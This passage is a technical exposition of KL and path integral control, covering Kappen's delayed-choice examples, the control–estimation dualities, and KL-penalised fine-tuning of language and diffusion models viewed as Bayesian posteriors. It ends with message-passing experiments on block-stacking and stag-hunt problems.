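The second integral averages to zero, because each kick is independent of the push chosen just before it. The first averages to KL(p ‖ q), so the total expected cost is again λ KL(p ‖ q) + ⟨R⟩, which is minimized by p* = q exp(−R/λ)/Z. In his lecture *Path integral control theory* (2020), Kappen presents p* and the distribution produced by the optimal control u* as two solutions to the same problem, and cites Girsanov's theorem for the claim that they are identical.

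For the discrete controller, the control cost of a trajectory was log p/q, and the total cost was the same for every trajectory. In continuous time, the control cost is only the first integral, so the total varies with the noise, although its average is the same.

### One target: the linear-quadratic case

The simplest example has no drift and no state cost along the way, g equal to 1, a control cost of u²/2, and an end cost of ½αx². The controller wants to finish near zero, and α sets how much it matters. Comparing u²/2 with λu²/(2ν) shows that λ = ν. Let T now stand for the time to go, t₁ − t. An uncontrolled particle that starts at x finishes in a Gaussian distribution with mean x and variance νT, so one can work out the average of exp(−αy²/2ν) over its final position y exactly. It gives

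J(x, t) = αx²/(2(1 + αT)) + (ν/2) log(1 + αT),

u = −αx/(1 + αT).

The control pulls the particle toward zero, and for a given x it pulls harder as the deadline approaches. When α is very large, so that the particle practically has to finish at zero, the control approaches −x/T, the drift of a Brownian bridge that ends at zero.

The noise ν raises the cost but does not appear in the control, which Kappen notes is a general property of linear-quadratic problems. The best controller is the same with or without noise, so to see how noise changes the best action, we need a problem with at least two good outcomes.

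### Two targets: delayed choice

Keep everything the same, but now require the particle to finish at either +1 or −1. More exactly, the end cost is zero within a very narrow slit around each target and infinite everywhere else. Then exp(−φ/λ) is 1 inside the slits and 0 outside, and ψ is the probability that an uncontrolled particle ends in one of them:

ψ(x, t) ∝ exp(−(x − 1)²/2νT) + exp(−(x + 1)²/2νT).

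The missing factor depends on the width of the slits. It adds a large constant to the cost but doesn't affect the control. The two exponentials combine into exp(−(x² + 1)/2νT) × 2 cosh(x/νT). Taking −ν times the logarithm gives, up to terms that do not depend on x,

J(x, t) = x²/(2T) − ν log [2 cosh(x/νT)],

and the control is minus the slope of J:

u = (tanh(x/νT) − x)/T.

Brownian bridges give the same answer more directly. A particle that will end at +1 has drift (1 − x)/T, and one that will end at −1 has drift (−1 − x)/T. Since the ending is uncertain, the optimal control is the average of the two drifts, weighted by the posterior probability of each ending. The probability of +1 minus the probability of −1 is tanh(x/νT), so the average is (tanh(x/νT) − x)/T. This is also Todorov's mixing rule from the discrete case, with one controller for each target.

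Near the middle, tanh(x/νT) is approximately x/νT, so

u ≈ (x/T) (1/νT − 1).

At x = 0 the control is always zero, but the response to a small displacement depends on νT. If νT is greater than 1, the bracket is negative and the control pushes the particle back toward the middle. If νT is less than 1, the control pushes the particle further out, toward the nearer target. With ν = 1, this change happens when one unit of time is left.

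The table shows the control for a particle at x = 0.2 with ν = 1. The last column gives the control that would be optimal without noise.

| Time to go | Probability of ending at +1 | Optimal control | Noise-free control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.55 | −0.05 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.60 | −0.003 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 1.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 7.64 | 8.00 |

With two units of time left, the optimal controller pushes the particle slightly away from the nearer target. Noise alone will typically move the particle by √2 in that time, which is further than the distance to either target. Effort spent pushing it right would be wasted if the noise then carried it left. It is better to follow Kappen's general principle of delaying decisions when the future is uncertain, by keeping both targets within reach and letting the noise carry the particle part of the way.

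As the noise goes to zero, tanh(x/νT) tends to +1 for any positive x and −1 for any negative x. The deterministic controller therefore heads straight for the nearer target from the start, however far away the deadline is. At exactly x = 0, the two targets are equally good. Kappen ran both controllers from x = 0 with two units of time to go and the same noise sequence. Early on, the deterministic controller drove the particle away from the middle, while the stochastic one used smaller pushes and kept it near the middle until about one unit of time was left.

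Kappen calls the change at νT = 1 "symmetry breaking", a term from physics. A hot piece of iron has no overall magnetisation. When it cools below a critical temperature, it becomes magnetised in one direction or the other, even though the physical laws are the same for both. In the control problem, νT corresponds to temperature, and it falls as the deadline approaches. Above 1, the cost-to-go has a single valley at x = 0. Below 1, the middle becomes a hump between two valleys, whose positions satisfy x = tanh(x/νT), the textbook equation for the magnetisation of a simple magnet. The valleys are at ±0.71 when νT is 0.8 and at ±0.96 when it is 0.5. The cost-to-go remains symmetric, but the particle breaks the symmetry by leaving the middle on one side or the other.

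From x = 0, the optimal trajectories are an equal mixture of Brownian bridges to +1 and to −1. On average, those that end at +1 move toward it at a constant rate from the start, and their behavior does not change at νT = 1. The threshold is in the control rule. Early on, the current position gives little information about where the trajectory will end, so the pushes appropriate to the two endpoints nearly cancel.

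The threshold also depends on there being no state cost along the way. Kappen points out that with such a cost, the optimal control could in principle switch several times between staying in the middle and committing to one side.

The drunken spider's problem is less symmetric. In Kappen's version, home is at x = 0, straight across a bridge 0.2 wide, and the nearest way around the lake is at x = −6. The spider moves forward at a constant speed, reaches the lake after one unit of time, spends four units passing it, and has one more unit to get home. Steering sideways with control u costs u²/2 per unit of time. Without noise, reaching the bridge from x costs x²/2, while going around costs whatever it takes to reach −6, plus 18 for the final return to 0. The two routes cost the same at x = −6, and a spider that starts between there and the bridge should take the bridge.

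Kappen's simulations reproduced this when ν was 0.001 but not when it was 0.1. At the higher value, an unsteered spider strays by about 0.63 over four units of time, while the edge of the bridge is only 0.1 from its centre. The cost-to-go then increased toward the bridge and was lowest for a spider starting some way beyond −6, where it was unlikely to fall into the lake from the shore.

### Kalman's duality and the one that generalises

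Kappen traces the logarithmic substitution to Erwin Schrödinger and credits Wendell Fleming with first using it in control theory, in 1978. Fleming's *Optimal Control of Markov Diffusion Processes*, from that year, works in the opposite direction, using control theory to estimate the probability that a randomly moving system stays inside a region for a given time. That probability obeys a linear equation, and taking its logarithm turns the probability into the cost-to-go of a control problem.

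The linear equation also resembles Schrödinger's equation for a quantum particle, with λ in place of Planck's constant. Kappen considers the resemblance superficial because the quantum wave function is complex, so its equation is equivalent to two coupled real equations, whereas ψ is real and needs only one.

The link between control and estimation is older. Around 1960, Rudolf Kalman noticed that two standard problems lead to the same kind of equation. In the first, a controller keeps a linear system near zero at a quadratic cost. The second is the estimation problem that the Kalman filter solves. For a single variable, let the system's drift be ax and its noise variance c² per unit of time. The controller pushes with strength b and pays ½(qx² + ru²), so its cost-to-go has a curvature V that satisfies

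−dV/dt = q + 2aV − (b²/r)V².

The filter measures hx with noise variance s², and the variance Σ of its error satisfies

dΣ/dt = c² + 2aΣ − (h²/s²)Σ².

The equations match if time runs in opposite directions and, in several dimensions, the matrices are transposed. *Arrow of Time in Estimation and Control* (Kim and Mehta, 2024) quotes Kalman's procedure, in which reversing time is the last of three steps.

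This match pairs V with Σ, but the negative logarithm of a Gaussian with variance Σ has curvature 1/Σ. Todorov therefore rewrote the filter equation for P = 1/Σ:

dP/dt = h²/s² − 2aP − c²P².

It has the same form again, but the parts now correspond differently.

| Control problem | Kalman's pairing | Todorov's pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature of the cost-to-go, V | Error variance, Σ | Inverse error variance, 1/Σ |
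| State cost, q | Noise in the dynamics, c² | Precision of the measurements, h²/s² |
| Effectiveness of control, b²/r | Precision of the measurements, h²/s² | Noise in the dynamics, c² |
| Drift, a | a | −a |

Kappen's problem has the same pairing as Todorov's, in which state costs act as evidence and control corresponds to noise. Changing the sign of the drift is equivalent to reversing time again, which cancels the first reversal, so the controller and the estimator both work backward through the same dynamics.

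The example with one target fits this pairing. As a function of x, exp(−J/ν) is proportional to a Gaussian with variance ν/α + νT. An estimator would get the same Gaussian from a measurement of the final position that gave zero with error variance ν/α, if the noise between now and then added variance νT. A heavier end cost (larger α) therefore corresponds to a more accurate measurement.

Todorov then replaced the linear drift and measurements with general functions, and the pairing still held. In this non-linear version, the evidence comes from a sensor that measures h(x) with standard noise and reads zero the whole time. The matching state cost is ½h(x)², because a zero reading is less likely in states where h is far from zero. Kalman's pairing is hard to extend in the same way because it uses matrix transposes, and a non-linear function has no obvious transpose. Todorov concluded that Kalman's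 duality was "an artifact of the LQG setting", meaning linear systems with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise.

Others had already connected control with non-linear estimation. In *Optimal control and nonlinear filtering for nondegenerate diffusion processes*, Fleming and Mitter (1982) applied a logarithmic transformation to the equation for a non-linear filter and obtained a Bellman equation. According to Kim and Mehta, this made minus the logarithm of the posterior density the value function of some control problem, but that problem was not specified until 2003, in Mitter and Newton's *A Variational Approach to Nonlinear Estimation*. Mitter and Newton started from Bayes' rule, using the fact that the posterior minimises the KL divergence from the prior plus the average negative log-likelihood. They then used Girsanov's theorem to turn the divergence into a quadratic control cost. Their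 argument reverses the derivation above, going from an estimation problem to a control problem, and it appeared two years before Kappen's letter.

Kim and Mehta dispute Todorov's verdict on Kalman's duality. They argue that the obstacle to extending it is the reversal of time, not the lack of linearity. In Kalman's version, the controls are the weights that an estimator puts on its measurements, chosen to minimise the variance of the error. The equation for the controlled system runs backward from the end, but each weight may depend only on measurements made so far, which accumulate forward in time. This causes no conflict for linear systems with Gaussian noise, because the best weights can be fixed in advance, but for non-linear systems they generally can't be. *Duality for Nonlinear Filtering II* (2022) nevertheless gives an exact extension that keeps the minimum-variance form, so Todorov's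 term "artifact" was too strong.

Both dualities therefore extend beyond linear systems. Kalman's turns the search for the best estimator into a control problem. The distribution of optimally controlled trajectories is a Bayesian posterior only in the other duality, which was developed by Fleming and Mitter, then Mitter and Newton, and later Todorov and Kappen.

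## What the exact result assumes, and which systems meet the assumptions

The exact result assumes that the controller can change the transition probabilities themselves and that, for some passive dynamics q, the KL divergence of the controlled dynamics from q matches the real cost of acting. It also assumes that the controller knows the model and observes the current state. Kappen and colleagues acknowledge that many control problems do not meet these assumptions.

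### Wind that the controller cannot cancel

In *Optimal Control via Combined Inference and Numerical Optimization*, Layeghi, Tonneau and Mistry (2021) applied KL control to simulated robots. They describe its central assumption as being that all the randomness in a system's motion comes from noise on the control input. A jittery motor meets this assumption because it could deliberately produce any movement that its jitter might cause.

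The KL formula assumes that the controller can change the probabilities of random outcomes, which may not be true when the randomness comes from gusts of wind. Suppose a drone hovers near a wall, and in the next second a gust will blow it into the wall with probability 0.1. A crash has a cost of 3, and the motors are too weak to prevent it. The KL formula gives the crash a weight of 0.1 × exp(−3) = 0.005 and staying in the air a weight of 0.9. The "optimal" crash probability is therefore 0.0055, with a total cost of 0.10, but the controller could achieve this only by making gusts rarer. The real drone crashes with probability 0.1 whatever it does, so its expected cost is 0.30.

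The continuous-time version fails in a similar way. Suppose the drone can push only forward and backward, but the wind also blows it sideways. The sideways noise adds a second-derivative term to the Bellman equation, and the logarithmic substitution turns part of that term into a square. The squared term from optimizing the control normally cancels this square, but the drone has no sideways control, so the equation stays non-linear. Wind along the drone's line of motion doesn't cause this problem if its gusts are small and Gaussian. The controller can't undo a particular gust, but the solution only requires it to shift the average motion.

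### Why precise motors are expensive

The KL penalty for a push also depends on how noisy the motor is. In continuous time, with λ = 1, the penalty for a push u is u²/(2ν) per unit of time, where ν is the noise variance. A robot might have two motors that use the same amount of electricity, one that moves it east and west with noise variance 1 and one that moves it north and south with variance 0.01. A push of 1 then has a penalty of 0.5 per second on the noisy motor and 50 on the quiet one.

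This can lead to strange plans. If a push of 1 moves the robot at one metre per second, then going one metre north in a second costs 50, while going nine metres east in a second costs only 40.5. If there were a charging point at each destination and only these pushes counted, the controller would send the robot to the farther one. A perfectly precise motor would have an infinite control cost, even though an engineer might pay extra for one.

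The exact solution allows only one λ, but giving both motors a control cost of u²/2 would require a λ of 1 for one and 0.01 for the other. In *Path Integral Control and Bounded Rationality*, Braun, Ortega and colleagues see some sense in linking control cost to noise, because it gives the controller more authority where the system varies most. But they note that the usual derivation imposes the link to make the equation linear.

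### Costs that no passive dynamics can reproduce

KL control starts from q and derives the cost of control from it. In practice, we more often start with actions whose effects and costs we already know, and we would have to find a q that reproduces them. Kappen and colleagues concede that, in general, such a q may not exist.

For example, suppose a robot faces a closed door. If it waits, the door opens with probability 0.2, at no cost. If it pushes, the door opens with probability 0.8, at a cost of 1. For KL control, log p/q plus a state cost must equal the cost of the action, whether or not the door opens. No single q meets this condition for both actions, because waiting requires "closed" to be four times as likely as "open" under q, and pushing requires the reverse.

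Since the controller minimises expected cost, we could require only that KL(p ‖ q) plus the state cost equal each action's cost *on average*. This weaker condition has a solution, in which q gives the door a probability of 0.159 of opening and the state cost is −0.006. But there may be no solution once we add a third action. Suppose that kicking the door opens it with probability 0.9. Under the fitted q and state cost, a kick would have to cost 1.34. If it costs 5 instead, because it damages the door, no choice of q and state cost fits all three actions.

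Even with two actions, matching the action costs to the KL costs isn't enough. The robot can get intermediate odds only by choosing at random between waiting and pushing, and the expected cost of doing so is higher than the KL cost of the resulting odds.

### Unknown models and hidden states

Kappen and colleagues assume a known model and say that an extension to unknown models would need a procedure based on sampling. Blumenthal and colleagues use this assumption to distinguish stochastic optimal control, which assumes known dynamics, from reinforcement learning, which finds good actions by trying them and observing the results.

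The two-step walker shows how a wrong model can raise the expected cost. Its policy was computed for uncontrolled steps that go up half the time, which gave an expected total cost of 0.92. If uncontrolled steps go up only 30% of the time, the same policy has an expected cost of 1.51, because each step up is a larger departure from q. The optimal policy for the true odds has an expected cost of 1.30.

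Hiding the state also raises the minimum achievable cost, even if the model is perfect. If the original walker can't observe its position, then after one step it doesn't know whether it is at +1 or −1. The posterior over trajectories still requires it to go up with probability 5/6 from +1 and 1/2 from −1, but the walker must use the same probability at both positions, so it can't produce that posterior. The best it can do is go up with probability 0.78 at each step, which raises the cost from 0.92 to 0.96.

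### What the temperature measures

The meaning of λ depends on the problem. In Kappen's continuous-time problem, λ is tied to physical noise, and it equals the noise variance ν if the objective penalizes a control u by u²/2. In other problems, q describes an agent's habitual behavior, and λ is a penalty on departing from it.

Braun and colleagues suggest another reading, in which λ sets the weight given to computation when making a decision. They start from bounded rationality, the idea that a decision-maker with limited resources has to weigh the benefit of a better choice against the resources needed to find it. To measure those resources, they use an argument from physics. Squeezing a gas particle into a smaller box takes work in proportion to the logarithm of the ratio of the volumes. A smaller box means less uncertainty about the particle's position, so narrowing down a probability distribution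 takes energy.

They also argue from three conditions on utility. It should depend only on probability, add where probabilities multiply, and be higher for more probable choices. Only a positive multiple of the logarithm of probability satisfies all three. A decision-maker with default probabilities q therefore chooses probabilities p that maximise expected utility minus λ KL(p ‖ q), which is KL control with utility in place of negative cost. On this account, the controller supplies the randomness and the system it controls is deterministic. Braun and colleagues say this explains why the noise in path integral control has to enter through the controls.

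The argument gives a reason for using the KL divergence, but the name "price of computation" overstates what the result measures. The penalty depends only on the probabilities before and after the decision, not on how hard the decision was. If someone has to say which of two numbers is prime and starts out thinking each equally likely, the penalty for becoming certain is λ log 2, whether the numbers have two digits or two hundred.

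The discrete problem has the same limits as the walker example, whatever λ stands for. As λ goes to infinity, p* tends to q. As λ goes to zero, p* concentrates on the lowest-cost trajectories that q allows, and if several tie, they share the probability in proportion to q.

Braun and colleagues describe the limit as λ goes to zero as perfect rationality, and recover a Bellman equation from it. But that equation minimizes over next states, not over actions with uncertain results. If we applied it to the drone, the probability of a gust would fall to zero along with λ, which is not rational. In continuous time, the limit also depends on what we hold fixed. If we fix the noise, the control cost falls to zero and the pushes can grow without bound. If we fix the control cost instead, the noise has to vanish, which leaves the deterministic controller that heads straight for the nearer target.

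At intermediate temperatures, a change in λ can change the whole plan. Kappen and colleagues placed two hunters on a 5 × 5 grid with a hare in each corner and a stag in the middle. The hunters had a few moves, which would be random without control. Each hunter could catch a hare alone, for a reward of 2, but catching the stag took both of them and earned 10. The most probable moves took each hunter to a hare at λ = 10 and both hunters to the stag at λ = 0.1.

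The exponential weights explain the difference. At λ = 10, catching the stag multiplies a trajectory's weight by exp(1), or 2.7, and catching two hares multiplies it by exp(0.4), or 1.5. The stag's advantage is small, and there are more ways to wander into a hare than to arrive at the stag together. At λ = 0.1, the factors are exp(100) and exp(40), so the trajectories that catch the stag far outweigh those that catch hares.

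One controller chooses the moves of both hunters to minimise a shared cost, so neither hunter has to worry about whether the other will turn up. Kappen and colleagues' suggestion that temperature could help explain how cooperation emerges therefore seems too strong.

### Language models: a system that fits

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far, and draws one. Developers then often fine-tune the model, which means training it further to raise some reward. The reward might come from a program that checks answers to math problems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it comes from a second model trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer.

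Many developers also penalise the model for drifting away from its original version. The goal is then to maximise

⟨r⟩ − λ KL(p ‖ q),

where q is the original model, p is the fine-tuned one, and r is the reward for a complete answer. Papers on language models usually write β for λ.

This is KL control, and for a model that only answers a question, it meets all four assumptions. The state is the text so far, and appending a token to it is deterministic. All the randomness comes from the model's choice of token, not from the environment. The developer chooses KL divergence as the penalty and uses the original model as q, so there is no need to find a q that matches some other penalty. The model has access to the whole text, and the developer can compute the probability of any token under q.

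The optimum is therefore p* = q exp(r/λ)/Z. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) was an early explanation of what this means for language models. The original model is the prior, exp(r/λ) is the evidence, and training with the penalty is variational inference that approximates the posterior.

Suppose the original model gives a wrong answer, with reward 0, with probability 0.9 and the right answer, with reward 1, with probability 0.1. If λ is 0.25, the wrong answer has weight 0.9 and the right answer has weight 0.1 × exp(4) = 5.46, so the right answer's new probability is 5.46/6.36, or 0.86. It would be 0.23 at λ = 1 and more than 0.999 at λ = 0.1.

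*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, for rewards of 0 and 1, the optimum adds 1/λ to the log-odds of a correct answer. If there are several correct answers, their relative probabilities don't change. If the penalty is on KL(q ‖ p) instead of KL(p ‖ q), the solution no longer reweights q by an exponential of the reward, and the same paper's formula gives the right answer a probability of 0.78 in the example.

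Korbak and colleagues think the penalty also preserves variety in the model's output. Without it, the best policy is to give only the answer with the highest reward, or the few that tie for it, even when the model should be able to write many good stories. They stress that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because variety does not itself raise expected reward. They conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning, and that one should first choose a target distribution and then decide how to approximate it.

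Later work supports the claim about variety. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that without a KL penalty, the diversity of a model's outputs keeps falling during training. A penalty preserves some of that diversity, but it lowers accuracy on the training tasks and can limit the improvement of a model that starts out weak. Some developers omit the penalty, which corresponds to β = 0 in the notation of *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026). The objective is then pure reward maximisation, with no posterior.

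The assumptions also fit less well when a model acts as an agent. *Follow the Winners* (de Vries, Lawrence and Dai, 2026) starts from the same posterior and cites Kappen's work for it, but treats agents that search the web or repair software as partially observed. The model doesn't choose the text that tools add to its context. A web page that fails to load is a random disturbance, and the true state of a server may be hidden.

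### Image generators: control through the noise

Diffusion models generate an image by starting from pure noise and refining it in many small steps. Flow matching models work in a similar way. Either kind can add fresh noise at each step, but in common use they typically add none after the start. Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, treat the fine-tuning of both as a control problem of Kappen's kind. The image X changes according to

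dX = [b(X, t) + σ(t) u(X, t)] dt + σ(t) dB,

where b is the original model's drift, dB is the noise, and u is the change that fine-tuning makes. The same factor σ multiplies the control and the noise, and the control cost is ½‖u‖². By Girsanov's theorem, that cost is a KL divergence from the original model. The only reward comes at the end, for the finished image.

The controller can steer the steps but can't choose the noise that the image starts from, so the exact result holds separately for each starting point. The average over starting points may not be the distribution that the developer wanted.

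Suppose a model has two equally likely starting points. It makes a good image with probability 0.9 from one and 0.1 from the other, so half of its images are good. Good images earn a reward of 1, other images earn 0, and λ = 1. Reweighting the finished images directly would make 73% of them good. Fine-tuning raises the two probabilities to 0.96 and 0.23 but leaves the starting points equally likely, so only 60% of the images are good. If the starting noise determines the image, as in a flow matching model without added noise, this fine-tuning changes nothing. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) also describes the bias as largest in that case.

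Domingo-Enrich and colleagues solve the problem by adding a lot of noise early in the process and reducing it to zero by the end. They call this schedule "memoryless" because the finished image does not depend on its starting point. In the example, either starting point would lead to a good image half the time before fine-tuning and 73% of the time after it. The developer needs this noise only during training, and the model can afterwards generate images with any amount of noise, including none.

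A method called adjoint matching finds the control. It generates images with the current model, works backward from each one to compute how a small change at each step would have affected the reward, and trains the model to make changes that increase the reward.

In their main experiment, they fine-tuned a text-to-image flow matching model using a reward model trained on human preferences. They ran the training three times, with 40,000 prompts each time, and evaluated the results on 1,000 other prompts. They varied a multiplier on the reward, and a higher multiplier means a lower temperature. The table gives average scores for images generated without added noise. ClipScore measures how well an image matches its prompt. HPS v2 is a different model of human preferences, not used in training. Diversity measures how much the images for one prompt differ.

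| Model | Reward multiplier | ClipScore | HPS v2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 28.3 | 17.9 | 56.5 |
| Adjoint matching | 1,000 | 31.4 | 23.3 | 43.1 |
| Adjoint matching | 2,500 | 31.6 | 24.1 | 39.9 |
| Adjoint matching | 12,500 | 31.7 | 24.5 | 37.2 |
| DRaFT-1 | – | 31.0 | 24.4 | 27.4 |

DRaFT-1 is an older method that optimizes the reward and relies on early stopping to stay near the original model. It scored about as well on preferences as adjoint matching but lost much more diversity. With adjoint matching, lower temperatures gave higher rewards and less diversity, as the theory predicts. We can't tell from the scores whether the model reached the posterior, because the exact posterior over images is unknown. In a one-dimensional example, where the result could be checked, the memoryless schedule gave the right distribution and constant noise did not.

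Two later papers build on the method. *Reinforce Adjoint Matching* (2026) points out that, at the optimum, the distribution of finished images changes, but the distribution of the noisy stages leading to any given finished image stays the same. *A unified perspective on fine-tuning and sampling with diffusion and flow models* (2026) refines adjoint matching and tests it on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3, two widely used image generators.

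*Weighted Adjoint Matching* (2026) departs further from the original problem by penalizing control more heavily at the start. Image generators form the outline of a picture before its details, so the heavier early penalty keeps outlines close to the original model's while fine-tuning adjusts the details. But a single temperature no longer relates the control penalty to the noise, so the exact result doesn't apply without modification.

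### Where training falls short of the posterior

If a system meets the assumptions, the ideal posterior exists and is optimal, but training isn't guaranteed to find it. For a language model, the backward message at each token is an average of exp(r/λ) over every way the original model might finish the answer. With 100,000 possible tokens and 100 left to write, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ ways, too many to average over directly, so developers adjust the model bit by bit from a limited number of sampled answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes PPO, a widely used training algorithm, as one approximate way to pursue the exact optimum.

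The trained model may also be unable to represent the posterior. Korbak and colleagues noted this possibility, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that it can cause the collapse that the penalty is meant to prevent. Ideally, the trained model would keep all of the original model's valid answers, in their original proportions, and drop the invalid ones. If it can't do that, it has to trade variety against validity, and a low temperature favours validity.

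An invented example shows how. Half of the original model's answers are valid. After fine-tuning, a varied model gives valid answers 95% of the time and keeps the original proportions among the valid answers and among the invalid ones. Its KL divergence from the original is 0.49. A repetitive model always gives the same valid answer, which the original gave 1% of the time, so its divergence is 4.61. At λ = 0.25, the varied model scores 0.95 − 0.12 = 0.83 and the repetitive one scores 1 − 1.15 = −0.15. At λ = 0.01, the repetitive model scores higher, with 0.954 against 0.945. The ideal model would score higher than both at either temperature, but it isn't available.

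Even if a network can represent the posterior, training only weakly penalises it for losing variety. Training minimises KL(p ‖ p*), and the penalty for finding only one of two equally good answers is just λ log 2. At λ = 0.01, that equals the penalty for being wrong 0.7% of the time. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes reasoning models' tendency to settle on one kind of solution to this direction of the divergence. Minimising KL(p* ‖ p) instead would encourage the model to cover every kind, but requires samples from the posterior, which are hard to get.

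Some developers limit drift by stopping training early instead of adding an explicit penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) questions whether the Bayesian result covers this, since a model stopped partway need not be the posterior for any temperature. It also cites experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues in which, at a given distance from the original model, an explicit penalty raised the reward model's score but not the true reward.

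Korbak and colleagues mention a regularity that their account doesn't explain: during training, reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The ideal posteriors follow this rule exactly if rewards under the original model have a Gaussian distribution. Lowering the temperature λ then raises the mean reward in proportion to 1/λ and the divergence in proportion to 1/λ². But the measurements were taken during training, when the model may not yet be an ideal posterior, so the match is only suggestive.

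*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) gives some idea of how closely a real system resembles the ideal. It compares the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a version that other researchers had fine-tuned under a small KL penalty. The reward came from an automatic check of whether the right objects were in the picture. On prompts that specified an arrangement, such as one object to the left of another, a single image from the fine-tuned model was correct for 92% of prompts. A person who looked through eight images from the original model found a correct one for only 52%.

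The posterior can make rare successes common, but it can't produce anything that has zero probability under q. Bhatnagar found 20 prompts that the fine-tuned model solved within 128 tries and the original did not. Given 1,024 tries, the original solved half of them. It's hard to tell whether success on the other ten is impossible for the original or just very rare. The original also solved three prompts that the fine-tuned model did not. The ideal would raise the odds of success on every prompt, so this result doesn't fit it, though chance or differences between the training reward and the judges may explain the mismatch.

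Finally, even a perfect posterior gives poor results if the reward is poor. Bhatnagar also compared single images from the fine-tuned model with the image that another AI model chose as the best of 16 from the original. The fine-tuned model led by 5.5 percentage points when people judged the images, and by almost twice that with an automatic judge similar to the training reward.

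## Computing the optimal control by message passing and sampling

When a system has too many states for the exact recursion, the two main ways to approximate the posterior over trajectories are passing messages between the parts of the system and simulating random trajectories weighted by their costs. Kappen and colleagues tried message passing on two toy problems in their 2012 paper. Most later work in robotics relies on sampling.

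### Stacking blocks

In the first problem, blocks stand in stacks on a ring of places. At each step, the uncontrolled system picks a place at random and either moves its top block one place left or right or leaves it there. In the smallest example, a tower of four blocks must move from place 1 to place 3 on a ring of four places in eight steps. Kappen and colleagues clamped the first and last arrangements and set no other cost. The posterior is then the distribution of random move sequences that finish with the tower in place 3.

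Each block has to travel two places, so no move can be wasted. With 12 choices at each step, there are about 430 million possible sequences, and only 588 succeed. The posterior gives those 588 equal probability, so the first block is as likely to go left as right. Kappen and colleagues then took the most probable move at each step, breaking ties at random. The resulting plan spreads the blocks out, one to each place, and then rebuilds the tower. Of the 588 successful sequences, 256 have one block in each place at the halfway point.

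The junction tree algorithm solved this example exactly. It merges variables into groups until the graph of groups has no loops, then passes messages between the groups. Its memory use grows exponentially with the size of the largest group, and for four blocks on six places with a horizon of 11 it needed about 15 gigabytes.

That figure reflects the algorithm more than the problem. The junction tree algorithm treats the height of each stack as a separate variable, so it stores combinations that can't occur, such as four blocks in every place. Four identical blocks can be arranged on six places in only 126 ways, so the ordinary backward recursion over whole arrangements would have been easy.

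For larger problems, Kappen and colleagues compared two approximate methods. Belief propagation sends messages between neighbouring variables and is exact if the graph has no loops. If there are loops, a message can travel around one and be counted again as new evidence, so the answer is approximate and the messages may never converge. The cluster variation method replaces the full distribution with many distributions over small, overlapping groups of variables, which must agree wherever they overlap. It then minimises an approximate free energy that corrects for counting the overlaps more than once. Kappen and colleagues used a slow version that always reaches a local minimum, which may not be close to the true posterior.

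They tested 50 random pairs of starting and goal arrangements for each combination of blocks and places. With four places, belief propagation quickly found a correct plan every time. With more places it failed to converge, largely regardless of the number of blocks. The cluster variation method found a correct plan in every run but took longer.

The largest problem had 40 blocks, 8 places and 80 steps. It had no set goal, but a state cost penalised spreading the blocks out, so the best final arrangement was a single tower in any place. Here λ multiplies the state cost, so it is not a temperature. This problem is harder than aiming for a given arrangement, because the calculation must also determine where the tower should go. Belief propagation gave no reliable result. The cluster variation method took about an hour per step and 27 megabytes of memory, and gave what Kappen and colleagues call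 an "apparently accurate" solution.

The paper has no exact solution to compare its result with, and describes the problem as too large for one. But 40 blocks can be arranged on 8 places in about 63 million ways, so the backward recursion would take around 10¹¹ operations and half a gigabyte for each step's messages, which is large but feasible on an ordinary computer. The experiment is therefore better evidence that approximate inference saves memory than that it solves problems no other method can.

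### Hunting stags and hares

The hunting problem is a stronger case because its state space really is too large. Ten hunters move on a grid of 400 cells, with 20 hares and 5 stags at fixed positions. Without control, each hunter stays put or moves to a neighbouring cell, with equal probability. The rewards depend only on the hunters' positions after ten steps, and are again 2 for each hunter on a hare's cell and 10 for a stag with at least two hunters on its cell.

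A factor graph shows how the weight ψ of a trajectory breaks up into factors. Circles stand for variables and squares for factors, and each square is linked to the variables it depends on. Here each hunter has a separate chain of positions, and the chains meet only at the factor for the final reward. That factor depends on the positions of all ten hunters, so a message from it to a single hunter would be a sum over the positions of the other nine, which has 400⁹, or about 10²³, terms.

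Kappen and colleagues avoided this by counting the hunters on each stag's cell. For each stag, they added a yes-or-no variable per hunter that indicates whether the hunter is on that cell. A counter then runs along the line of hunters and takes the value 0, 1 or "2 or more". The last factor in the line adds the stag's reward if the counter finishes at "2 or more". Each factor now involves at most three variables. With several stags, though, the counters link the same hunters repeatedly, which creates loops and makes belief propagation approximate again.

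The results resembled those of the exact example with two hunters. At λ = 10, every hunter went for a hare. At λ = 0.1, the hunters cooperated to catch stags, except for a few in one corner who were too far away to reach a stag in time and took hares.

Between these extremes, the estimated optimal cost changed abruptly near λ = 1. The change was sharper, and closer to 1, for ten hunters on 225 cells than for four hunters on 100 cells. Kappen and colleagues suggest a phase transition, but two system sizes are weak evidence for one. Belief propagation also needed more iterations as λ fell, and at very low values it sometimes failed to converge within 500 iterations. The method is therefore least reliable at the low temperatures where the hunters cooperate.

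The problem is named after the stag hunt, a game about trust. In one version, two hunters who both choose the stag get 3 each, a hunter who chooses a hare gets 1, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Neither knows what the other will choose. Both choosing the stag and both choosing hares are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither hunter would gain by switching alone. Game theorists call the stag equilibrium payoff dominant and the hare equilibrium risk dominant, and Kappen and colleagues use these names for their results at low and high temperature, respectively.

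But as in the two-hunter example, this is a joint optimisation of one shared cost, not equilibrium play between rivals.

### Why most random paths are wasted

For a continuous system such as a robot arm, simulating trajectories is often easier than passing messages. The path integral formula gives the optimal control as an average over uncontrolled paths, each weighted by exp(−cost/λ). Sampling enough paths makes the estimate as accurate as needed, but this can require a very large number of them.

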